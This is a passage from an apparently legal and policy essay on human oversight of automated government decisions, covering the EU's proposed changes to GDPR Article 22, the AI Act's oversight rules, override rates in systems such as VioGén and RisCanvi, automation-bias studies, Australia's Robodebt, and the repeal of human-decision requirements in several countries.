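The objection is stronger on contracts than on the change from a prohibition to a permission. A rule that allows something only in three situations forbids the same things as one that bans it except in those situations. The Commission's version might even make it clearer that the limit applies when nobody objects, a point some lawyers doubted before the SCHUFA ruling. Courts might interpret exceptions to a right more narrowly than conditions on a permission, but that is hard to predict. The change to the contract exception would have a more definite effect, because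 a bank with loan officers now has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide alone, and under the proposal it would not have to make that argument.

The proposal would change much less for governments, because it leaves the exception for decisions authorized by law essentially as it is. An agency would still need a statute that includes safeguards. Public bodies could benefit from the change when they act under contracts, for example as employers.

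The member governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the changes to Article 22 from their first draft in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. In April, Cyprus, which was chairing the talks, reintroduced a milder amendment. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April draft, the text kept the "right not to be subject" and the three exceptions unchanged. The draft moved the Commission's point about contracts to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding on their own.

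The May draft disappointed supporters of the Commission's plan. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) considered the clarification on contracts the most useful part of the rewrite and regretted that it survived only in the recital. The draft also told the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, to issue guidelines on the criteria for decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz objects that this would give more influence to the regulators whose strict interpretations prompted the reform. For officials who follow scores, those guidelines could matter more than the amendment, because the SCHUFA ruling left open how much reliance on a score is too much.

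The governments were cautious partly because of how the Commission had prepared the package. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) recorded that many delegations had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR's basic concepts. It concluded that simplification should not mean revising the GDPR's core principles.

On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The dispute had centered on cookie banners, the definition of personal data and AI training. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not list Article 22 among the main changes. If the text on Article 22 has not changed since May, the Council's version would leave the present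 prohibition largely intact.

The European Parliament has not agreed on its own position. Two of its committees are jointly responsible for the proposal, with lead negotiators from the center-right and the center-left. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. In October, Stroebele Romero (2026) described the groups in Parliament as still far from agreement in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

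Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. The EU's national leaders had asked for a deal before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until the EU adopts a new text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply there. The United Kingdom has already replaced the version of Article 22 it inherited.

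## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when an official genuinely makes the final decision, but the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, also covers software that only advises the official. The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, and sets requirements for other uses that it classes as high-risk. One requirement is human oversight, which under the Act means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and many systems that governments already use will have until August 2030 to comply.

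The Act places most duties on providers, who develop a system and sell it or put it into use, and on deployers, who use it. A welfare office that rents software from a company is a deployer, while an office that builds its own system is both a provider and a deployer.

### Government uses on the high-risk list

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses. They include AI that helps authorities decide whether someone qualifies for public benefits, or whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. For the police, the list covers lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, and tools that estimate someone's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of software that uses victims' statements, police reports and restraining orders to rate the danger of domestic violence.

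At the border, the list covers lie detectors, risk assessments of travelers, systems that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that identify people, except those that check travel documents. In the courts, it covers AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives software that drafts judgments as an example. The entry on elections covers AI meant to influence how people vote but does not mention software that counts votes.

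The list also omits some of the largest sources of government decisions. It has no entry for ordinary tax assessments, and under one of the Act's recitals, administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement. Another recital excludes from the Act software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Finland's automated decisions must follow such rules, so they would probably fall outside the Act. Systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes are also exempt from the Act.

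### Systems that only prepare a decision

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four situations in which this can apply. In the first three, the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. In the fourth, it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.

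The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or behavior. Software that turns scanned benefit applications into a database could therefore qualify, but a program that scores applicants for fraud could not. A program that summarizes medical files is harder to classify because the summary looks like preparation but may determine the result if the official never opens the file. A summary that evaluates the patient's health could also be profiling.

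The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it for the authorities. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending the requirement that providers register exempt systems in an EU database, according to *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The final law kept the requirement but shortened the form. Outsiders can therefore look for questionable classifications, as they have in the American inventory, but this is harder for police and migration systems, whose entries go into a non-public part of the database.

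### What the provider must build

If a company sells cities a program that recommends whether to end someone's housing benefit, Article 14 requires the company to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company can build oversight measures into the program or specify measures for the city to carry out. These measures must suit the risks, the setting and the program's degree of autonomy.

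According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the city's overseers must be able to understand the program's capabilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions, so the company might have to disclose that it tested the program on very few self-employed tenants. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the program rates a case at 80, for instance, an overseer needs to know whether that means an 80 percent chance that the tenant no longer qualifies or only a high position in a ranking.

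Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation, or decide not to use the program in a particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the program with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The remaining requirement is that the program enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning on the screen might satisfy this requirement, although awareness may do little to change how people work. Article 14 also qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate," so providers can argue that a cheap measure is adequate.

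Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not require them to examine each case. The city could let the program end benefits by itself while one employee monitored the overall results and could stop the program if necessary. Another article refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people, which suggests that the Act's drafters expected such arrangements.

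### What the agency must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Before first using a high-risk system, they must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will arrange human oversight.

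The requirement that overseers have authority is the most useful part of Article 26 for keeping people able to refuse a system's recommendation. A caseworker who needs a manager's approval for every departure from the software's recommendation arguably lacks the required authority. A rule like the Chinese one, which required judges to justify each rejection in writing, might also fall short of this requirement.

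Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. The agency, rather than the overseer, has the duty to suspend a dangerous system. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but an employee who simply rejects many recommendations has not reported a breach.

In 2026 the EU also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organizations that use AI of any kind previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The EU kept the stricter standard of competence for people who oversee high-risk systems.

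### Two people for a biometric match

The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from their faces or other physical features, typically at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either can block the action. The system's logs must also identify who did the checking, which would help anyone trying to prove that a check never happened.

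A recital allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who must confirm an identification. The rule covers only the identification, so if two employees agree that the man on camera is the one banned from a public building, a program could still decide what happens to him.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the government bodies most likely to use the technology. Police cannot waive the check on their own, because the exception depends on a law, but a national parliament could apparently exempt its own police and border guards.

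Separate limits apply when police use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need authorization, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review. If authorization is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. They do not need authorization for the first identification of a potential suspect if it rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the offense. In all of these searches, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. This rule requires some basis beyond the match, but it does not specify that a person must supply it.

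### Judges

Recital 61 states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity." No article repeats this sentence, so it is not binding. The binding rules treat software that drafts judgments as a high-risk product that courts may use if it meets the requirements. "Human-driven" is also vague and could describe a judge who signs a draft after changing a few words. France bans basing rulings on personality profiles, which is a narrower but much firmer rule.

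### An explanation of the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap that the GDPR's right to an explanation leaves when an official reviews the software's output. It applies to decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain to that person the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

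National or EU law can restrict the right in Article 86, which applies only where no other EU law provides it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. That seems right for fully automated decisions. Article 86 adds more for a welfare applicant whose caseworker followed a software recommendation, because the applicant could learn that the software existed and what part it played. The agency still does not have to show that the caseworker thought about the case.

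### How the Act differs from Article 22

Unlike the wiretap statute in *Giordano*, the AI Act does not make a human decision a condition of a valid government act. If a European city ends someone's benefits with a system that nobody oversees, the city has broken the AI Act, but the Act does not invalidate the decision. National administrative law determines whether the decision stands, as it does after a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

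Article 22 of the GDPR binds the organization responsible for a decision, including a credit agency whose score others follow closely. The AI Act also binds the company that builds the system, even if it never handles a real case. This helps when officials would otherwise receive software they cannot interpret or switch off.

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, whereas the AI Act allows them if the system meets the Act's requirements. Complying with one law does not excuse a breach of the other. A city that lets software end benefits on its own while a well-trained employee monitors it could satisfy the AI Act and still violate Article 22 if no statute authorized the automation. If caseworkers examined every file, Article 22 would not apply, but the city would still need a compliant system and competent overseers.

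The two laws also differ in who can enforce them. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to the data protection authority, take the organization to court and claim compensation. Under the AI Act, anyone, including a campaign group or a company, can complain to the national regulator, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. But the Act gives the person affected no express right to sue the agency for poor oversight or to receive a ruling on the complaint. Regulators can fine companies up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk rules. As under the GDPR, each country decides to what extent its regulators may fine public authorities.

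### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply to government uses on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. It attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national regulators. The proposal to amend Article 22 is separate and still under negotiation.

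| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, including benefits, policing, migration and courts | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |
| Older AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and borders | December 31, 2030 | December 31, 2030 |

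The 2030 deadline in the third row used to cover systems already in use by August 2026, but for uses on the Annex III list it now covers those in use before December 2, 2027. An agency that installs a system in November 2027 can therefore wait more than two and a half years to comply, while one that installs a new system a month later must comply at once. This gives agencies and their suppliers a reason to install systems before the cutoff.

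The grace period also covers later copies of an older system, but a significant change to the design ends it. In 2029, a city could apparently buy a copy of a program first sold in 2027 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the oversight rules. Companies often update language models, so the limit on design changes may affect those models more than older kinds of software, though much will depend on which updates count as significant.

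The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the new law did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rules also appear to exempt deployers of older systems for now. An applicant demanding an explanation today would probably have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

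### Standards and guidance

The Act is worded generally and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a provider follows an officially recognized standard, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards on subjects that include human oversight.

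The draft standard on human oversight came out on August 7, 2026, and the public could comment until October 7, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from DIN, Germany's standards institute. A standard on quality management is already finished, according to Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the oversight standard as mainly for organizations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service, so the standard is unlikely to determine how many benefit cases one caseworker can responsibly oversee.

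Official guidance is also late. The European Commission had until February 2, 2026, to explain which systems are high-risk, but it published only a draft for comment in May, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), and does not appear to have finished it. datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that these guidelines will not be binding and do not cover the oversight requirements themselves. The Act requires the Commission to write separate guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own advice on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

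On November 27, 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for oversight because private committees are writing the standard that will largely decide, in practice, how much control human overseers must have over a system.

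## How often human reviewers overrule machines

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to reject a high-risk system's recommendation, but does not require them to reject any. The usual measure of how often they do is the override rate, which ranges from about 0.5 to 5 percent in the best-known European systems.

A low override rate can mean that the software is nearly always right, that reviewers approve results without examining them, or that they notice mistakes but say nothing because disagreeing takes time or could hurt their careers. The US Supreme Court and the EU's Court of Justice have drawn different conclusions from low rates. Even a tiny rate does not prove that the power to refuse is gone, as federal grand juries showed when they began turning prosecutors down in 2025.

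### Planting known errors

An agency can find out which explanation is right by adding wrong recommendations to the ones reviewers check. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage and records whether the screeners notice.

Suppose reviewers at each of three benefits offices overrule 20 of every 1,000 machine recommendations. An auditor adds 100 recommendations known to be wrong to each office's queue. If reviewers approve any of these, the auditor cancels them before they affect a real claimant. Reviewers also record what they think of each recommendation in a note their managers cannot read.

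| Office (all figures invented) | Ordinary cases overruled, per 1,000 | Planted errors noticed in private notes, of 100 | Planted errors overruled, of 100 | Implied software errors, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 85 | 82 | about 24 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 10 | about 200 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 10 | about 200 |

The last column divides the ordinary overrides by the share of planted errors that the office caught. Office A catches 82 percent, so its 20 overrides suggest about 24 real errors, of which four go uncorrected. Offices B and C catch 10 percent, so their 20 overrides suggest about 200 errors, of which 180 go uncorrected. Reviewers in office B don't look for errors, while those in office C notice them but don't report them, so more training would not help office C.

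The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every ordinary override was correct. The auditor should therefore copy mistakes the software has made, and add some recommendations that look odd but are right, to expose reviewers who reject things at random. A hundred planted errors also give only a rough estimate, since an office that catches 10 of them might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 5 and 18 percent.

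None of the agencies below appears to have published such a test, so their override rates have to be interpreted using what else is known about the work.

### Job centers in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centers began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions. About a third of them landed in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most help. They had no right of appeal. Counselors could change the result but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The figure comes from a 2015 labor ministry document, so it describes the program's early period.

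Counselors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3 percent of them had done it at least once. But they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counselor. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average that December, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions that the software could not answer from existing records.

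The rate nevertheless understates how much the counselors decided. They entered most of the answers themselves, and the unemployed person could not see the options. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counselor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and staff at the same office said they made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018) reports that many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted. Reviewers who control the inputs have little need to override the output, so their disagreement is not recorded.

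Poland stopped using the program in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*.

### Prisons in Catalonia

RisCanvi, software that Catalonia introduced in 2009, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, escape or become violent. Staff use it when they consider parole and temporary leave. About 100 of its 750 daily users are "validators," who decide whether to accept the risk level. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, estimated in an interview that they agreed with the software "in 95% of cases, if not more," according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

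Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the software for the Catalan government, applied it to people who left prison in 2015 and checked who had reoffended by 2020. The full version rated only 28 percent of those who later committed violent crimes as high risk, and it gave the same rating to 10 percent of those who did not. Because fewer than 7 percent of the whole group reoffended violently, only about one in six of the people rated high risk did.

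Those errors do not prove that the validators should have objected, because people are bad at predicting rare events too. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds that it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. Similar accuracy would make frequent agreement reasonable, but experts working alone should still disagree with a more lenient tool fairly often, usually by being stricter. The 95 percent agreement may mean that seeing the score changes their minds.

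### Domestic violence cases in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to a woman who reports a violent partner. The program uses her answers to assign a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. The most quoted statistic about VioGén is that officers keep the risk level it assigns 95 percent of the time.

Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (July 2026) reports that officers have changed only about 5 percent of VioGén scores, but this figure probably describes police work more than a decade ago. The article cites Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), which took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that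 officers left 95 percent of scores unchanged, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the older figure. The interior ministry replaced the questionnaire in 2019 and has also announced a major overhaul of the whole program, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

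Martínez Cristóbal also writes that workers accept 70 to 90 percent of algorithmic recommendations, even absurd ones. His source is an AI vendor, so the claim deserves little weight.

Officers may raise a VioGén score but not lower it, so the 5 percent figure leaves out every case in which an officer thought the score was too high. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is a strong reason to want officers to raise more scores, but the finding doesn't help them identify which ones. The psychologist in charge of the system estimates that about one in 10,000 women who report is later killed, so very few women with low scores are killed, and those cases are hard to spot.

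People do reject software's results in some settings, such as the screening of European airline passengers. Officials there look for a few real suspects among many false alarms, so they have reason to expect the software to be wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show what a reviewer would have decided without the software, which field data cannot. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

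The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that they trusted the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this but found that people followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find that pattern. The researchers suggest that officials had become more wary after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

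These results count against the idea that people obey computers simply because they are computers. They also suggest that override rates can mislead, because a reviewer who corrects the software only when it favors people he is prejudiced against will appear active and independent. But each participant made a hypothetical decision with time to think, under conditions very different from a Polish counselor's daily work.

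*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, used the planted-error method with a language model. In the study, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnosis, against 85 percent for the rest, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. The sample was small and the doctors were not officials, but if that much training did not protect them, the warnings about automation bias that the AI Act expects are unlikely to have much effect.

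In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without a biased recommendation, participants picked white and nonwhite candidates about equally. When the AI strongly favored one group, they followed it in up to 90 percent of cases, whichever group it favored. Unlike the Dutch participants, they followed the AI whether its recommendations matched common stereotypes or went against them.

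Good algorithmic advice helps reviewers. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with a version of the RisCanvi algorithm than without it, and that professionals and students of relevant subjects improved more than people recruited online. A rule that simply pushed reviewers to disagree more often would lose these gains in accuracy.

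### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they seldom recognize which recommendations are wrong and their corrections often make results worse.

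Green's second and more damaging argument is that the rules legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Vendors can blame the agency for using the tool badly, and the agency can blame the employee. The public gets a false sense of security, and a system the agency should not have bought stays in use. VioGén fits this description to some extent, since officials can reply that the officer was free to raise the score.

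He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that their proposed form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. His advice has not been widely taken. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American proposals.

One reply is that reviewers fail because of how agencies organize the work. Green himself told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule," according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Giving each reviewer fewer cases would allow more time for each one, but the agency would lose much of the saving that led it to buy the software.

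Another option is to have reviewers decide before they see the output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. The system's errors reduced their accuracy most when they saw its answer before forming their own. Deciding first also produces a record of what the reviewer thought, which Catalonia lacks. An agency that could not do this in every case could do it in a random sample.

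Interface design can also slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made 199 participants wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. People relied less on wrong answers than when the AI's answer simply came with an explanation, but they liked these interfaces less, so a busy office would probably switch them off if it could.

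These replies are stronger against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms than against his claim about legitimacy. An agency can point to a human reviewer even if it has paid for none of these measures. So even people who think human review can work have reason to demand evidence beforehand, as Green does, and planting errors for reviewers to catch would supply it.

### What happened when Australia removed the check

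Human reviewers may gather evidence besides exercising judgment, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The welfare agency compared each person's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly income the person had reported while on benefits. Before 2015, when the two did not match, staff usually investigated and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency sent a letter telling the person to explain the difference. If the person did not reply or had no records, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

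Averaging a year's income across its fortnights gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits for the other half earned $13,000 in total. Averaging assigns them $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they wrongly appear to have been overpaid.

Before Robodebt, the government carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year. At the scheme's height, it started about that many in a week. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal." It calculated that Robodebt had saved about A$406 million, against a forecast saving of A$4.7 billion,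 and had cost about A$971 million.

Staff had helped most by obtaining the payslips. A reviewer who saw only the averaged income figure would have approved the same debts. Similarly, Michigan's MiDAS system produced many false accusations even when staff took some part.

People at other levels could have stopped Robodebt and did not. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but ministers went ahead with a proposal that did not mention the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 warning that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. Debts did not need her approval, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

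### When a reviewer can really refuse

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion. Four minutes is hardly enough to ask 16 questions, let alone consider whether the result is wrong. Since a legislature cannot tell in advance how long a case should take, it could require agencies to publish caseloads and to set them by testing how many planted errors reviewers catch as the number of cases rises.

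The reviewer also needs information the software did not have, or at least the original evidence. In Robodebt that meant payslips, and in a disability case it would mean the full medical file rather than a summary. Someone who checks a recommendation against data the same program selected can catch an error in reasoning but not a missing fact.

A reviewer with authority can change the result in either direction without a supervisor's permission, and nothing should happen until the reviewer has acted. Spanish officers have half of this authority because they can only raise a score. An employee who can object only after the letter has gone out has even less.

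Protection for reviewers who overrule a machine is the hardest condition to secure. Martínez Cristóbal writes that when a Spanish prisoner commits a crime on leave, an official who overruled the software's score takes the blame, while one who followed it can call the mistake a failure of the protocol. Requiring written justifications only from officials who disagree with the software makes this worse. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of decisions that follow the score, and by keeping individual override rates out of performance reviews. These measures don't help employees whose managers can dismiss them without cause, so reviewers' independence also depends on civil service protections that governments can remove.

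## How durable human-decision requirements are

A government that finds a human-decision requirement inconvenient can repeal it or work around it. The difficulty of repeal depends mainly on the requirement's legal rank, which determines who has to agree.

| Kind of rule | What removal takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive directive | A new directive from the same office | US safeguards for government AI, replaced in 2025 |
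| Agency regulation | A proposal, public comments and a final rule | US job protections for career staff, cut in 2026 |
| Statute | A vote of the legislature and, in many countries, a president's signature | Changes in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Louisiana |
| EU regulation | A Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and Council | Article 22 of the GDPR, still under negotiation |
| US Constitution | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | The criminal jury |

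### Directives and regulations

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits. Where practicable, agencies also had to have a human consider any challenge and let people choose a human instead of the AI. The opt-out did not apply to AI used only to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

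Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply. Four months later, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) replaced the memorandum. It still requires human oversight of high-impact AI and, when appropriate, "timely human review and a chance to appeal." It dropped the opt-out and the duty to notify people, and it exempts small pilot programs from most of the safeguards.

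Both memoranda set the same standard for waiving safeguards, allowing a waiver if a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), a comparison published by the Federation of American Scientists, also describes the new standard as more permissive. Human review thus survived a change of president in a weaker form, though it already had many exceptions. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person who is refused a review cannot sue under it.

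Regulations take longer to undo. In April 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, adopted a rule protecting career employees whom a president might move into posts without job security. President Trump ordered a reversal on his first day back in office in January 2025. OPM had to publish a proposal and consider comments first, so it did not remove the protections until February 2026.

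### Statutes

Brazil's 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have a human being (a "natural person") review decisions that software had made alone. The government removed the human requirement before the law took effect, and Congress tried to restore it in 2019. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restored wording in *Mensagem nº 288* (Presidência da República, 2019), arguing that human review would make many startups' business plans unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. The argument about startups was weak, because the vetoed clause required the data protection authority to consider an organization's size when writing the detailed rules.

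Congress needed the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators to override the veto. It overrode five of Bolsonaro's other vetoes of the same law but not this one, so one program may now review another's decision, according to Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the federal data-processing company. An AI bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), proposed a new right to human participation in decisions, but the right would take account of the state of the technology and so could shrink as software improves. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it as of May 2026, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

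The United Kingdom kept a right to human intervention but changed when it applies. In 2021 a government taskforce proposed deleting Article 22, which Britain had inherited from the EU. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, called this a "step backwards," and her office suggested extending the article to partly automated decisions instead, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a general ban on fully automated decisions only for significant ones that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organization may let software decide if it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

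A human may therefore review a decision only after it has caused harm. *Computer says no* (2025), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigned against the change, describes a mother of three in London who wrongly lost her housing benefit in 2021. Her lawyers believe a fraud-detection algorithm was responsible. By the time the council admitted its mistake three years later, she owed about £20,000 in rent and faced eviction.

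In August 2024, Louisiana took the decision about who may seek parole largely out of human hands. Prisoners there can now generally seek it only if a computerized tool rates them a low risk. The tool relies heavily on facts that prisoners cannot change, such as their criminal record and their work history before prison. One nearly blind 70-year-old man lost his chance of a hearing because it rated him a moderate risk. Parole board members can still refuse a prisoner with a low score, but they cannot grant parole to one with a higher score. These prisoners have little recourse under the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that it gives no right to parole.

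A legislature can also reverse a court ruling that enforced a human-decision requirement. After Gerry Adams won his appeal because the Secretary of State had not personally considered his detention, other former detainees had possible claims for compensation. In 2023 Parliament declared that a junior minister's decision had always been enough and blocked the claims. The High Court in Belfast ruled in 2024 that these provisions were incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a ruling does not cancel a statute in the UK, and in 2025 the government proposed replacement provisions with a similar aim.

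### Why a legislature cannot bind its successors

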